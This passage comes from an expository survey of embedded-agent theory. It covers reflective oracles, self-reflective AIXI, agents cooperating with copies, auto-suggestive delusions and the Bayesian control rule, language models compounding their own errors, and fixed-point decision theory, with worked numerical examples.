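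Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled this. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the sequences that make it fail, so the negative result shows only that the usual proof of learning can't be used.

### Oracles that answer questions about their users

The missing grain of truth needs a set of hypotheses that includes the agents who reason with it. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano supplied the main tool in 2015. A *reflective oracle* is an imaginary device that programs can consult. It answers questions of this form:

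Is the probability that program M, with access to this same oracle, outputs 1 after history h greater than p?

For a program that always produces an output, the oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

This freedom prevents the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3, then does the opposite of what the answer implies: it outputs 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Always answering yes would make the probability 0, and always answering no would make it 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. It has to answer yes 70 percent of the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, where either answer is allowed. Random answers let the probability take values between 0 and 1, which removes the kind of jump that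 left the contrary person without an accurate forecast.

A program can use the oracle to find any such probability to any precision, by testing whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten tests locate it to within about a thousandth. Programs with access to the oracle can therefore average over all such programs and use the result to plan and act. An AIXI that works this way is itself one of the programs it averages over. If several of them interact, each has a grain of truth about the others, meaning that it gives their actual behaviour some probability from the start, and their predictions of one another converge to the truth.

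Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had already studied repeated games in which everyone sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs. They showed that if players' beliefs contain a grain of truth, and the players hold separate beliefs about each opponent and respond optimally, they eventually play something close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could do better by changing their policy while the others keep theirs. The theorem had to assume the grain of truth, which reflective oracles provide.

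### An agent that has to trust itself

Wyeth combines the oracle with a single mixture over actions and percepts. The resulting agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

E[total future reward | h, a]

where the expectation includes a forecast of its own later actions. Wyeth calls this self-reflective AIXI. It is an *evidential* agent, meaning that it treats its action as evidence about everything connected with that action.

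The robot at the nuclear site benefits from modelling itself. After enough visits, its self-model gives a 20 percent chance that it will smash equipment in the radioactive room, so it values another visit at −12 and stays out. It needs no special theory of radiation or memory to do this. It also avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, because its mixture gives every finite history a positive probability. The cosmic-ray problem arises when learning pushes the probability of an action very close to zero, and Wyeth leaves open what happens then.

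Forecasting its own later actions also leaves the agent stranded on its island if it doesn't trust itself to swim. Wyeth tried to show that enough self-trust is sufficient. The assumption is

ξ ≥ (1 − δ) × ψ^π

where ξ is the agent's mixture, ψ is the true environment, which must be deterministic, and ψ^π is the history that results when the agent follows its actual policy in it. For a small enough δ, the theorem was meant to guarantee nearly optimal behaviour. Wyeth has since marked it as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

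Suppose the agent on the island is 99 percent sure that it will stay, and nearly all of the remaining 1 percent is on jumping and then sinking. It stays, so its forecast of itself is excellent and satisfies the assumption with a δ of 0.01, but it earns 5 when it could have earned 10. The agent can trust itself to do what it actually does without trusting itself to do well if it did something else. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a special "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

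### Hypotheses about whole universes

Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, develops the single mixture furthest. Its mixture ρ is over whole universes that include the agent, and the weight of each universe λ changes twice in each turn. When the agent acts, they become

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

and they change again, by the same rule, when the percept arrives. AIXI has no step that corresponds to this formula.

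To choose an action, the agent considers how the weights would change if it took each one. In a set of deterministic universes, taking an action rules out every universe where the agent does something else. The agent picks the action that leaves the best universes.

How much this matters depends on the prior. If the weight of each universe is just the weight of its policy multiplied by the weight of its environment, the agent behaves exactly like a decoupled one. Meulemans and colleagues measure the departure from this by

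S = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

where π and ν are the policy and environment that make up λ. They call S the degree of *functional similarity*. Suppose an agent thinks that it and its neighbour are each equally likely to cooperate or defect, but expects their choices to match 90 percent of the time. A universe in which both cooperate has weight 0.45, compared with 0.25 if the choices were independent, so S is 0.85 bits. For a universe in which only the agent cooperates, the weight is 0.05 and S is −2.3 bits. The average over all four universes is 0.53 bits, which is how much the agent's own choice tells it about its neighbour's.

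Coupled beliefs should also improve prediction, because the bound on total loss is lower by S bits in universes where S is positive. Meulemans and colleagues caution that this is only a bound, and that coupled and uncoupled priors sometimes give identical predictions.

To ensure a grain of truth, they use either reflective oracles or a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*, which they prove exists. It is a universal mixture over programs that can consult the mixture itself. If a program never produces an output, a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability arbitrarily to 0 or 1, whereas the new device leaves it unassigned. However, all agents that use the new device must share one prior, and they can consult it only a limited number of times before each output, so they can plan only approximately.

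### Cooperating with a copy

The *twin prisoner's dilemma* shows how coupled beliefs can change behaviour. An agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself, and each chooses without seeing the other's move. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. An agent whose estimate of p doesn't depend on its own action expects 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so both copies defect and each get 1.

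An embedded agent conditions on its own move. If q is the probability that the two moves match, it expects 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, from defecting. Cooperation is better when q is above 3/4. With the 90 percent match in the example above, the agent expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. With a perfect copy, it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so each copy cooperates and gets 2, although neither influences the other.

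So far the agent has known how similar its opponent is. Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical agents that have to work this out over many rounds, while caring only about the reward in the current one. Each gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. If m is the probability that a random policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far, then after a run of mutual defection the probability of a copy is

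α / [α + (1 − α) × m]

The payoffs make cooperation worthwhile once this is above one half. Suppose α is 0.2 and the pool is such that m falls as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. They start cooperating because they had both defected in the earlier rounds, and each matching move was evidence that the other agent was a copy. But m can't fall below the share of the pool that always defects. If that share is 0.1, agents with α below about 0.09 keep defecting forever.

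The argument therefore depends on the size of α, and Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity to justify a large value. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit policy takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000. They also prove that simplicity-weighted priors always couple agent and environment, and that universes exist with arbitrarily high degrees of functional similarity, whichever language is used to measure simplicity.

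This supports some coupling, but not necessarily a large α. The saving of 1,000 bits is relative to one particular unrelated policy, and the weights of the many other unrelated policies add up. The size of α depends on how many bits the language needs to express "the same policy again". If that takes three bits, the odds of a copy are about one to eight. In the example, those odds are good enough for cooperation eventually, but not in a single round, where cooperation requires better than even odds or separate evidence that the opponent is a copy.

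Michael Timothy Bennett objects to description-length priors more generally, because how short a program is depends on the machine that interprets it. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. With such a prior, the choice of language can determine whether two agents ever cooperate, and nothing in the theory establishes which language is right.

### When almost anything is an equilibrium

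Mutual cooperation between the twins isn't a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting if the other's move stayed fixed. Meulemans and colleagues define a different equilibrium, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including any link it believes exists between its choices and those of other agents. Those beliefs must also match what happens.

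The twins qualify. Suppose each assigns probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both defecting, and let ε shrink to zero. For any ε above zero, an agent that considers defecting concludes that its twin would defect too. It therefore cooperates, and it never observes anything that contradicts its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games with visible moves, embedded agents with a grain of truth get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of this kind.

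However, the second condition tests beliefs only about what the agents actually do. In more general environments, where agents also have to learn what rewards their actions bring, Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. For example, an agent that believes any departure from its routine would be a disaster never departs from it, and so never discovers its mistake. The agent that takes five dollars because it expects nothing from taking the ten is in an equilibrium of this sort. We can therefore infer very little about how well agents will do from their convergence to such an equilibrium.

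Decoupled agents have the same problem, but coupled beliefs can make it worse. For the problem to arise, a decoupled agent has to believe that an unusual action would cause a disaster, while an embedded agent need only believe that taking the action would be a sign of living in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues see exploration as the likely remedy, but note that random exploration can disable the agent.

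In a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, the agents evaluate departures from their policies using a common, externally given distribution over universes instead of their private beliefs. Cooperation between the twins is also an equilibrium in this sense if the distribution reflects the fact that they are copies. But the theorist has to supply the distribution, so the theorist, rather than the agent, has to determine what would happen if the agent acted differently.

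Cooperation may not require an agent to include itself in its model. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled agent with a hypothesis that the environment copies its move. Given enough initial weight on this hypothesis, the agent also learns to cooperate with its twin. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes its twin's, but its predictions are just as good. Wyeth makes the related point that, with reflective oracles, Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures and a single joint mixture agree on the probability of every history to within a constant factor. In Wyeth's view, Self-AIXI approximately learns that it is embedded, and a joint predictor can learn that it isn't.

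A constant factor amounts to only a fixed number of bits, which matters little over a long life. But in a single game against a copy, the agent has no time to learn, and those bits may determine whether it cooperates. The strongest reason to prefer hypotheses about whole universes is therefore that they give the right prediction for the right reason, and so may also predict correctly in situations the agent hasn't met before.

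### What no computer can run

None of these agents can run on a computer. A program can approximate AIXI's mixture ξ from below, but can't determine how close the approximation is. AIXI's exact choices are even harder to compute. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on a nearly optimal action, but there is no general way to determine when they have settled. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that the same is true of the answers of some reflective oracles. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a point in favour of the version of AIXI that uses such an oracle, because a program could approximate that agent better and better the longer it ran. Meulemans and colleagues say that their embedded agents are uncomputable and have to consider uncomputable universes.

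Wyeth no longer expects this line of work to explain how an agent should reason with limited resources, since an agent with AIXI's computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. A real system will also probably lack a grain of truth, because its hypotheses won't include a world that contains exactly itself. The convergence theorems then don't apply, and nobody knows whether its predictions would be slightly worse or fail badly.

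The agents in these theorems also need to consult the same oracle. Its answers come from one fixed point chosen in advance, so the agents' predictions about one another are consistent. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency". Two systems from different makers, meeting for the first time, would have to make their predictions consistent by themselves, and the theory doesn't yet explain how they could.

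## Treating one's own outputs as interventions

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn about the world from their own actions as well as from their observations. This is useful when an agent's actions depend on hidden facts about the world. But a system that acts on a guess may count that action as evidence and wrongly become certain that the guess was right. One protection is to have the system update its beliefs about the world from its observations but not from its own past actions.

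### Two doors

A prize is equally likely to be behind door A or door B. An expert who can see through the doors always opens the right one. Recordings of many such games show only which door the expert opened and what was behind it. A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each door half the time and always finds the prize.

This is a perfect model of the expert. If the expert picks A, then by Bayes' rule

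P(prize at A | pick A) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

Now the model takes the expert's place and picks each door as often as the expert would. It can't see through the doors, so its pick is random. If it picks A and then applies the same formula to its own pick, it becomes certain that the prize is behind A. It would have been just as certain of B if it had picked B. Half the time the prize won't be behind the door it picked, even though the model gave that outcome probability zero.

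The formula fails because the model's pick, unlike the expert's, doesn't depend on where the prize is. The model should keep its probability at one half until the door opens, and then move it to 1 or 0.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, gave the first full account of such errors in sequence models, which predict each symbol of a sequence from the ones before it. They call these errors *auto-suggestive delusions*. (In their version, the wrong box contains a frog.)

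### Conditioning and intervening

Write s for the hidden state, here the location of the prize. The state comes first, then the action a, then the observation o, so the model of the expert is

P(s, a, o) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(o | s, a)

To *condition* on an action is to keep only the cases in which it occurs and rescale their probabilities. States in which the expert often takes that action then become more probable. To *intervene* is to replace the factor P(a | s) with a rule that sets the action to a in every state. The standard notation for this is do(a). Since the action no longer depends on the state, it is no evidence about the state, and P(s | do(a)) = P(s). The two forecasts of the next observation are

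P(o | a) = the sum over all s of P(s | a) × P(o | s, a)

P(o | do(a)) = the sum over all s of P(s) × P(o | s, a)

Both use the same knowledge of what the action does in each state, and differ only in the probability they assign to each state. If the system can already see the state, the two agree. They nearly agree if its observations reveal most of what the expert knew, so Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible in many practical tasks.

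Choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes what. Suppose the host waits for the player to pick a door and then puts the prize behind it. The recordings would look the same as before, but a player who picked A could now be certain that the prize was there, even if the pick was random. A model could not learn which game it was in from recordings alone, however many it had.

### The Bayesian control rule

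Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already turned this distinction into a general rule for acting. A designer doesn't know which of several environments a system will face, but has an expert policy for each. Let m stand for an environment together with its expert, and P(m) for its initial probability. After two turns, the probability of m and the whole history is

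P(m) × P(a₁ | m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × P(a₂ | m, a₁, o₁) × P(o₂ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂)

Ordinary Bayesian updating weights each m by this entire product. If the system itself produced a₁ and a₂, they are interventions, so the second and fourth factors become 1 for every m. The weight that remains is

P(m) × P(o₁ | m, a₁) × P(o₂ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂)

The likelihoods of the actions have dropped out, and those of the observations have stayed. The actions still appear as conditions, because what an observation means depends on what the system did to get it. Dividing by the sum over all m gives P(m | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂), and the *Bayesian control rule* gives the next action the probability

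the sum over all m of P(a₃ | m, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) × P(m | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂)

The system can draw an expert m at random according to its current beliefs and act as that expert would. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Ortega and Braun derive it by finding the system that stays closest, on average, to the right expert. They treat past actions as interventions and measure distance in extra bits.

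Treating outputs as interventions removes the factor that Meulemans and colleagues use to reweight their universes after each action. This gives a system that predicts its own actions the same protection that AIXI has because AIXI doesn't predict its own.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that has five arms. The best arm pays 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. A system that imitates this expert without knowing the best arm starts by giving each arm a 20 percent chance of being best. Suppose it pulls arm 3. Its probability that arm 3 is best then becomes:

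| Result of the pull | Counting the pull as evidence | Treating the pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | 82% | 43% |
| Doesn't pay | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the system becomes more confident in arm 3 even when that arm gives no reward. In one simulation of this, the system pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although arm 1 was best and only five rounds gave a reward. In a second run it mostly chose arm 2, and in a third it happened to settle on arm 1. In three runs with the control rule, the system tried more arms early on and chose arm 1 in 14 of the last 15 rounds. Six short runs are weak evidence, but the table shows why they turned out this way.

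Ortega and Braun prove that the control rule finds the right expert under certain conditions, and describe how it can fail otherwise. Two hypotheses may make the same predictions about everything the system will see under one policy, and differ only in a region it would reach under another. A system that redraws its expert at every step may never follow the second policy long enough to reach that region. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) adds that even where the rule approaches the expert's behaviour, it may not be the fastest way to discover the hidden state, which can require deliberate exploration.

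### Teaching a network the difference

A neural network trained on recordings learns a single function from the history to the probabilities of the next symbol, so it has no separate factor P(a | s) for an engineer to delete. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training, using a method they call *counterfactual teaching*. The network picks a door and play continues from that pick, while an expert who can see the prize names the door they would have picked. Training then raises the probability that the network gives to the expert's door, whichever door the network opened. The network learns to predict observations as usual, from what was behind the door it opened. A flexible enough network trained on both signals learns to treat its past actions as interventions.

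This method needs an expert available during training. If a recorded expert opened B and the network picks A, the recording doesn't show what would happen after A. Another recording that begins with A can't be used instead, because in that game the prize was behind A. More recordings would have the same bias, so Ortega and colleagues left imitation from recordings alone as an open problem.

Researchers have since approached the problem by adding assumptions about what is hidden. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes methods for cases where the expert sees a hidden context that stays fixed throughout each episode. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) relates the problem to *causal confusion*, in which a network that imitates drivers learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is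 already on. The driver was reacting to a hazard, which caused both the braking and the light. Like the work of Ortega and colleagues, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) starts from the mismatch between demonstrations, which record what experts do of their own accord, and the actions an imitator takes under its own policy, which are interventions.

### Learning from one's own attempts

A system may not need the expert if it can act and see what happens. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows why. Suppose the model in the two-door game plays 1,000 games itself. Its picks don't depend on where the prize is, so about 500 of them succeed. If it retrains on these games, it learns that picking door A finds the prize half the time. It still conditions on its pick, but in these data conditioning gives the same answer as intervening.

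Mixing in the old recordings would spoil this. If half the games came from the expert and weren't labelled as such, the model would learn that a pick succeeds 75 percent of the time. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a symbol from outside and the same symbol from the model as two different symbols. This makes learning harder, because three binary symbols have 8 possible sequences, but 64 if each can come from either source.

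The model also needs real feedback. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model that generates a lot of text and then retrains on it will only confirm its delusions. If a model writes that the prize is behind door A and later reads that sentence, it has no new evidence about where the prize is, because nobody has opened the door.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of its code never changed, while the last five were random in each game. Experts who knew the whole code flipped only the switches that needed it, and the lock opened. A small network trained on their games could learn the first ten settings but could not determine the last five. After flipping some of those last five switches, it predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts.

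Douglas and colleagues used relative entropy to measure the gap between the network's forecasts of success and the true chances. The gap fell from 1.39 to 0.18 after the network retrained on its own games, including the failures. Retraining made the forecasts more accurate but barely improved the network's play, raising its success rate from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The expert recordings were still valuable, because a network that learned only from random play succeeded in 0.05 percent of games.

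### Expecting to play badly later

Douglas and colleagues also identify a failure, which they call *predictor-policy incoherence*, that can occur when nothing in the surroundings is hidden. Engineers sometimes turn a predictor into an agent by giving it a win as the game's outcome and using the moves it predicts are most likely. The resulting agent may avoid good plans because the predictor predicts that the agent will carry them out badly.

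Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

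The agent therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would choose two more, because no other sequence that starts with a diamond wins, and so it would win every time. The predictor's predictions, which are correct for the random players, are therefore wrong for the agent that uses it.

Treating the first card as an intervention wouldn't help, because a random player's first card isn't evidence of anything hidden. The error is in the forecast of the later cards. Self-AIXI makes a similar mistake on its island, where it stays ashore because it doesn't expect to swim. In more varied data, the first move can be evidence about the player. If a few experts and many poor players open the same way, someone who opens that way is probably a poor player.

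Retraining on the agent's own games corrects the forecast. The agent now always follows a first diamond with two more, so a first diamond is twice as likely to win as a first heart. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1, and the agent's chance of winning rises from 67 percent to 75, 83 and 90 percent. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process approaches an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, provided the original players sometimes take each available action.

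They also tried it on noughts and crosses. They trained a network on all 255,168 possible games, then had it play as a winner would against an opponent that moved at random. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of retraining, the network's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second. But the measure of incoherence for the first player fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. The rise doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decrease only in the long run, but it leaves unclear whether greater coherence caused the better scores.

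### Language models that repeat their mistakes

A language model adds each word it produces to the text from which it predicts the next. People who write about a menu have usually seen it, so their sentences are good evidence of what is on it, but a model's sentence may only be a guess. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it to tacos. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a model which guesses that Maxwell wrote a certain paper may go on to write as if this were established.

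Experiments have found that models make more errors when their earlier answers contain errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then edited the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With a correct record, very large models were almost perfect at the hundredth turn. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though each new step was as easy as before. Larger models were no less susceptible.

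Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over likely continuations. Their context also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have made each turn more independent. Removing the earlier history helped other models too, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain the result.

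*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Failed attempts in the text reduced performance by 10 to 20 percent, and the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. External feedback didn't eliminate the effect, which doesn't fit the example of the two doors very well, since an empty room behind door A should end the delusion at once. Part of the effect may be imitation of nearby text.

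A model might also infer from wrong answers what sort of writer it is continuing, since a page of bad arithmetic is usually followed by more. Developers can try to break this pattern by training models on examples of mistakes and their corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models did not improve significantly, and they often repeated a mistake after noticing it. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the failure to differences between the artificial mistakes and the models' own, which supports the case for training models on their own outputs.

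### When an action really is evidence

Ignoring the model's pick is right in the two-door game because the prize doesn't affect that pick. But an embedded agent's actions can depend on things it can't observe, including its own condition, and those actions then carry information that the control rule discards.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Suppose 10 percent of people carry it, and that carriers pet a kitten 80 percent of the time and other people 20 percent. Someone who has just petted a kitten then has a 31 percent chance of being a carrier. If seeing a doctor is worthwhile when that chance is above 20 percent, they should go. The control rule would leave the estimate at 10 percent, so they would not go.

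The causal agent that Everitt and colleagues define treats only the action it is considering as an intervention, and treats its past actions as evidence. It pets the kitten because petting doesn't cause the parasite, but afterwards it counts the petting as evidence that it has the parasite. An evidential agent refuses to pet the kitten because petting would be evidence of the parasite. One version of the evidential agent also reasons that since it wouldn't pet a kitten if it met one, it probably doesn't have the parasite and needn't see a doctor.

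Counting past actions as evidence is safe only if the agent knows how its own actions depend on the hidden state. The model with two doors went wrong because it used the expert's probabilities for its own pick. If it had known that it picks A half the time wherever the prize is, ordinary conditioning would have given

P(prize at A | pick A) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The control rule is therefore a substitute for an accurate self-model. It protects a system whose self-model is poor, but it also discards information that the system could get from its own outputs if its self-model were accurate. For example, the rule would stop the robot at the nuclear site from inferring from its own erratic behaviour that radiation was affecting it.

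Even the smaller cut has a drawback when others predict the agent's actions. In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent takes both boxes. Everitt and colleagues add a contract that costs 300,000 dollars and imposes a fine of 2,000 dollars for taking both. If the causal agent can sign before the prediction, it signs, takes only the closed box and ends up with 700,000 dollars. An evidential agent takes only the closed box without a contract and gets the full million. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer, and add that neither handles the link between an agent and a copy of itself, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because that link is logical and not causal.

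A system can recover some of the lost information by treating what it is inclined to do as an observation, and what it then does as an intervention. The idea comes from Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl. Their paper *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* studies gambling machines whose payouts depend on hidden factors that also influence the player's choice. Suppose a casino uses cameras to read its customers' moods, and sets its two machines so that the one a player feels drawn to pays 10 percent of the time and the other pays 50 percent. If players feel drawn to each machine equally often, a player who chooses by coin toss will find that both pay 30 percent of the time. A player who notices which machine they feel drawn to and plays the other one wins half the time.

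An algorithm that averages over such inclinations keeps earning less than one that uses them. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim warn in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* that the total shortfall may grow without limit. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the method from single choices to sequences of decisions. The method works only if the system can detect its inclination before it acts. It also doesn't restore cooperation between copies of an agent. An agent may take its own inclination to cooperate as a sign that its copy will cooperate, but if it treats its final move as an intervention, it still expects to gain by defecting.

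## Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

A system can treat its outputs as interventions only if it can identify which events are its outputs. In the designs described so far, engineers make this distinction by labelling some variables as actions and others as observations. *Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, is meant to work without these labels. Its agents have only beliefs, and an agent's actions are the beliefs that come true because it holds them. Demski set out the theory, drawing on ideas from Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and others.

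Suppose, for example, that a sugar pill cures only patients who are confident that it will, even if they know it is sugar. Either expectation would then be correct, so patients may as well expect the cure.

### Choosing between accurate beliefs

An agent with an ordinary prior can't make this choice. If its prior gives the pill no chance of working, the pill doesn't work, and nothing prompts the agent to reconsider. FixDT therefore starts with a function b instead of a prior. The function takes a probability distribution p, covering everything the agent might believe, and returns b(p), the distribution the agent expects to be correct if it believes p. An ordinary prior is the special case in which b returns the same output for every input, because the agent's beliefs make no difference to events.

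The agent then has to settle on a p that meets two conditions:

- The *epistemic constraint* is that b(p) = p, so that believing p doesn't make p wrong.
- The *instrumental constraint* is that no other distribution that meets the epistemic constraint has a higher expected utility.

Suppose a patient who gives the pill a probability p of working has a 3p² − 2p³ chance of a cure, the same curve as for the bank with three depositors. The epistemic constraint leaves 0, 1/2 and 1, the values of p that equal the chance of a cure. The instrumental constraint rules out all but 1, where a cure is certain.

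A seemingly simpler rule lets the agent believe whatever has the best results, accurate or not. One objection is that an agent that adopts p because b(p) looks attractive relies on b(p) to choose, so b(p) is what it really believes. The world would then respond to b(p), producing b(b(p)). This objection assumes that the world responds to the beliefs the agent actually uses, but a newspaper that reports on bank runs can print one number and privately believe another, and its readers respond to the printed number.

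Demski also requires b to be continuous, which guarantees that a fixed point exists, and interprets the requirement as a limit on how precisely agents know their own beliefs.

The instrumental constraint makes FixDT a theory of agents and not just of forecasters. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) considers systems that should only answer questions, and concludes that they shouldn't choose among self-fulfilling answers. In its example, a founder asks such a system how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. An answer of 0.1 or 0.9 would make itself true, and so would 0.8, but only precariously. The question gives no grounds for choosing among these answers, so picking one would be a decision about the founder's future.

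The paper proposes that the system report a set of probabilities instead. Requiring only that the resulting chance lie in the set is too weak, because the full range from 0 to 1 always meets that requirement. The paper therefore looks for a fixed point among sets, using an operator that never returns a smaller set when given a larger one. Such an operator always has a smallest fixed point, which covers the full range only if the answer is that indeterminate.

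### Mixing hypotheses

An agent that is unsure which function is right can take a weighted average of several. If one function always gives rain a probability of 0.2 and another always gives it 0.6, equal weights produce 0.4, as they would with ordinary probabilities.

A function can also express a partial belief, which corrects one feature of p and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a weather hypothesis moves the probability of rain to 0.2 and otherwise changes p as little as possible. A street hypothesis removes any probability that p gives to rain on a dry street or to a wet street without rain, and rescales what remains. Neither hypothesis is a full forecast, but together they give a 0.2 chance of rain and a wet street and a 0.8 chance of neither. Both hypotheses leave this distribution unchanged, so it is a fixed point of their average whatever their weights. The weights matter only when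 hypotheses conflict. This is also the only fixed point that doesn't rule out either outcome in advance.

### Connecting a motor to a belief

So far the agent has chosen only probabilities, and it would need a second procedure to choose its movements. Demski avoids this by connecting motors directly to beliefs. For example, a motor might turn on whenever the robot assigns a probability above 3/4 to that motor turning on. The robot then moves by expecting to move, much as Adams and colleagues think people do, and a single choice of p determines both its beliefs and its movements.

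The theory doesn't treat motors as special. If troops go wherever their general expects them to be, their positions are the general's actions in the same sense that a typist's finger movements are the typist's actions. The theory doesn't treat observations as special either. A hypothesis can pull p towards a sensor's reading, and if the hypothesis has enough weight, the effect resembles an ordinary Bayesian update.

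However, if an engineer has to tell the robot which events respond to its beliefs, the engineer is in effect giving it a list of actions. The theory adds something only if the robot finds out for itself which events these are.

### Which lamp responds

The machine with two lamps faces this problem in its simplest form, because it doesn't know which lamp its motor controls and which depends on the coin. A reply to Demski showed how a FixDT agent could find out. Let x be the machine's probability that the left lamp will be on in the next second, and y its probability that the right lamp will be on. The machine considers two hypotheses:

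- *Left is mine*: the left lamp comes on with probability f(x), and the right lamp with probability 1/2.
- *Right is mine*: the right lamp comes on with probability f(y), and the left lamp with probability 1/2.

The function f describes how the motor responds to a belief. The reply used

f(x) = 1/2 + 1/2 × ∛(2x − 1)

This motor exaggerates the machine's beliefs. If the machine believes its lamp has a 60 percent chance of being on, the motor lights it 79 percent of the time. The belief matches the actual frequency only at 0, 50 and 100 percent.

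Write w for the current weight of *left is mine*. The machine's beliefs are accurate by its own lights if

x = w × f(x) + (1 − w) × 1/2

y = (1 − w) × f(y) + w × 1/2

The equation for x has three solutions: 1/2, 1/2 + w^(3/2)/2 and 1/2 − w^(3/2)/2. At the start w is 1/2, so the machine's belief about each lamp can be 0.677, 0.5 or 0.323. If the machine gains utility from every lit lamp, it picks 0.677 for both.

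Suppose the left lamp is in fact the machine's own. That lamp now comes on with probability f(0.677), or 0.85. If the left lamp comes on and the right one stays dark, *left is mine* had given this result a probability of 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.43, and *right is mine* had given it 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.07. By Bayes' rule, w rises from 0.5 to 0.85. The machine then solves the two equations again with the new weight. A typical run goes like this:

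| Seconds | Left lamp | Right lamp | Weight of *left is mine* | Belief that left will be on | Belief that right will be on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | on | off | 85% | 89% | 53% |
| 2 | on | on | 89% | 92% | 52% |
| 3 | on | off | 96% | 97% | 50% |
| 4 | on | on | 97% | 98% | 50% |

From here, each second with the left lamp lit roughly doubles the odds in favour of *left is mine*. The machine's belief about the left lamp becomes a command, while its belief about the right lamp becomes a forecast of a coin toss. There is a 7 percent chance that the evidence from the first second is misleading, but later evidence corrects the mistake.

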